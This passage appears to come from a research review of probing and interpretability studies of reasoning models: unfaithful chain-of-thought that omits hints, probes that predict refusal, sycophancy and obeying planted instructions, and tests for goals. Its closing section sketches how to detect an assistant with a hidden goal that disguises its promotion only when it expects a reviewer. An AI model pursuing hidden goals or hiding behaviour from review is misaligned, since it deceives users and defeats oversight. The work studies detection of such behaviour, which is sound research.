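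Young also searched for keywords and found signs that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that final answers leave out much of the reasoning, whether or not it mentions the hint. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

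*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning may be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint the model was given. For example, the hint might lead the model to consider option B, but the reasons it then writes might still determine its answer.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) probed three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using only responses that never mentioned the hint. Before a model had written any reasoning, probes predicted whether it would switch to the hinted answer, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. In one test on Qwen-3-8B, another probe identified which option was hinted. Its accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to the chance level of 25% in the middle, and 95% near the end.

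Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that this may involve a form of planning ahead, but they did not test whether the models use the information the probes recover. The hint stays in the prompt, so a model can attend to it again when it is about to answer. The probes also recovered the hint when the model's answer didn't follow it, so recovering a hint doesn't necessarily mean the model is working toward that answer. The early prediction may just reflect how difficult the question is.

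### Predicting what a reasoning model will do

In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) predicted six broader behaviours in four reasoning models. These included refusing a harmful request, siding with a user who is in the wrong, and obeying instructions planted in a document.

After each sentence of a response, they had the model finish the response ten times and counted how often the behaviour occurred. They then trained a linear probe to predict this frequency from the model's hidden state at the end of the sentence. In 64 to 91% of cases, depending on the model and behaviour, the probe correctly predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not to occur.

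A probe trained only on finished answers did much worse early in the reasoning. The signs that a model has refused apparently differ from the signs that it is going to refuse. The same may be true of deception, so a detector trained on deceptive answers could miss the signs that a model is preparing to give one.

Kortukov and colleagues describe the predictive features as capturing the model's intentions, which goes further than their evidence. They compared the probe's predictions with random guessing and with the average frequency of each behaviour, but not with predictions made from the text alone.

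They also used a probe to control the models' output, by generating several candidates for each sentence and keeping the one with the best probe score. For Qwen3-14B, this raised the share of answers that favoured a short-term reward from 26.3% to 77.3%, or lowered it to 4.3%. The method is useful, but it only selects among sentences the model has generated, so it doesn't show that the model relies on the features the probe detects.

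One of their results is evidence against settled intentions. When a model answered the same prompt ten times, the behaviour appeared in some answers but not others for 23 to 88% of prompts, so the prompt alone had not determined what the model would do in those cases.

### When an agent acts against its beliefs

An observer might suspect a hidden goal when a model's actions don't match its beliefs. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found such mismatches in a setting with nothing to hide. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20b moved through a small grid drawn in text, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal.

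The researchers used probes to estimate where the model "believed" it was and whether it had the key. They estimated how much it valued each position from the moves it made. The belief-action gap is the expected value that the model gives up by not choosing the best move:

gap = highest expected value of any move − expected value of the chosen move

Suppose the probes give a 70% chance that the model places itself in cell A and a 30% chance of cell B. Moving right is worth 1 from A and 0 from B, so its expected value is 0.70. Moving up is worth 0.2 from A and 0.6 from B, so its expected value is 0.32. If the model moves up, the gap between its choice and the better move is 0.38.

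Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 when the researchers forced a move before any reasoning to 0.268 after reasoning. The model's moves became more consistent with its estimated beliefs, even though those beliefs became harder to read. The location probe's accuracy fell from 34.8% to 13.1%.

The size of the drop is uncertain, because Okcu and colleagues estimated the values separately before and after reasoning. The estimates from before reasoning predicted only 29.2% of moves in new positions, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. But some mismatches are clear without these estimates. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. A test for deception therefore can't treat every conflict between a model's knowledge and its output as a sign of hidden intent.

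To find out when the model settled on a move, the researchers also made it choose at many points in its reasoning. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. When the model announced a decision in its text, its preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens, so during that stretch it had something like an unstated target.

The written reasoning still strongly influenced the model's move. When the researchers gave the model part of its reasoning from a different decision, it gave the move from that decision an average probability of about 0.6 to 0.67. Steering the hidden states near the end of the reasoning produced the intended move in only 3.6% of cases, no more than steering in a random direction did. Replacing those states entirely worked in 20.8%. At least in this task, someone who reads the reasoning is seeing something that affects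 the model's move.

### What a test of goal-directedness would add

A plan for one word can end once the model produces that word, whereas a goal should lead the model to pursue the same target in different contexts and to find another way when something blocks the first.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with gpt-oss-20b in similar grids. Rotating the grids, reflecting them, or swapping the start with the goal did not significantly affect performance. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

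Then they removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress, as in many games. An observer who saw only these moves might conclude that the model wanted keys, so a test of goals needs decoys as well as obstacles.

A model that fails to reach a goal may still be pursuing it with an inaccurate map. Arghal and colleagues decoded the model's internal map of the grid and found that, on average, 57.9% of its wrong moves would have been right if that map had been accurate.

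The hidden states also contained some information about later moves. Before the model began reasoning, a decoder correctly predicted all five of its next moves 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. However, a model crossing open ground often repeats a move, which makes its moves easier to predict. Activation patching worked only when the researchers changed every layer at once, either at the grid or just before the move, so the causal evidence for an internal plan is weak.

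The prompt also told the model its goal. Testing for an unstated goal is harder. Suppose a shopping assistant has a hidden goal of selling Skylark kites, an invented brand. The table gives some untested predictions.

| Change to the conversation | Hidden goal | Learned association with kites |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks about a beach trip or a present | The model leads the user towards a Skylark kite | It rarely mentions the brand |
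| The user says the shop has sold out | It suggests another shop, or waiting | It repeats its advice or names another brand |
| The user mentions a kite-shaped lamp | It ignores the lamp or returns to Skylark kites | It may bring up Skylark anyway |
| Researchers suppress "Skylark" inside the model | The steps towards the sale disappear too | Mainly the name disappears |

The suppression test applies the standard for planning words to a longer conversation. It may be hard in practice, because a hidden goal might not produce any single revealing word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting instead from a general action, such as making a recommendation, and tracing which features caused it. Researchers would first have to find a direction in the hidden states that represents the action.

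Even a model that passed all these tests might not be hiding its preference, since it might admit it if asked. To test for concealment, researchers could tell the model in half of the conversations that a reviewer will check for bias. If the model promoted Skylark in both halves but disguised the promotion only when it expected a review, that would be evidence of hiding. If it never explained its preference, the omission could be innocent, as it can be when a model doesn't mention a hint.
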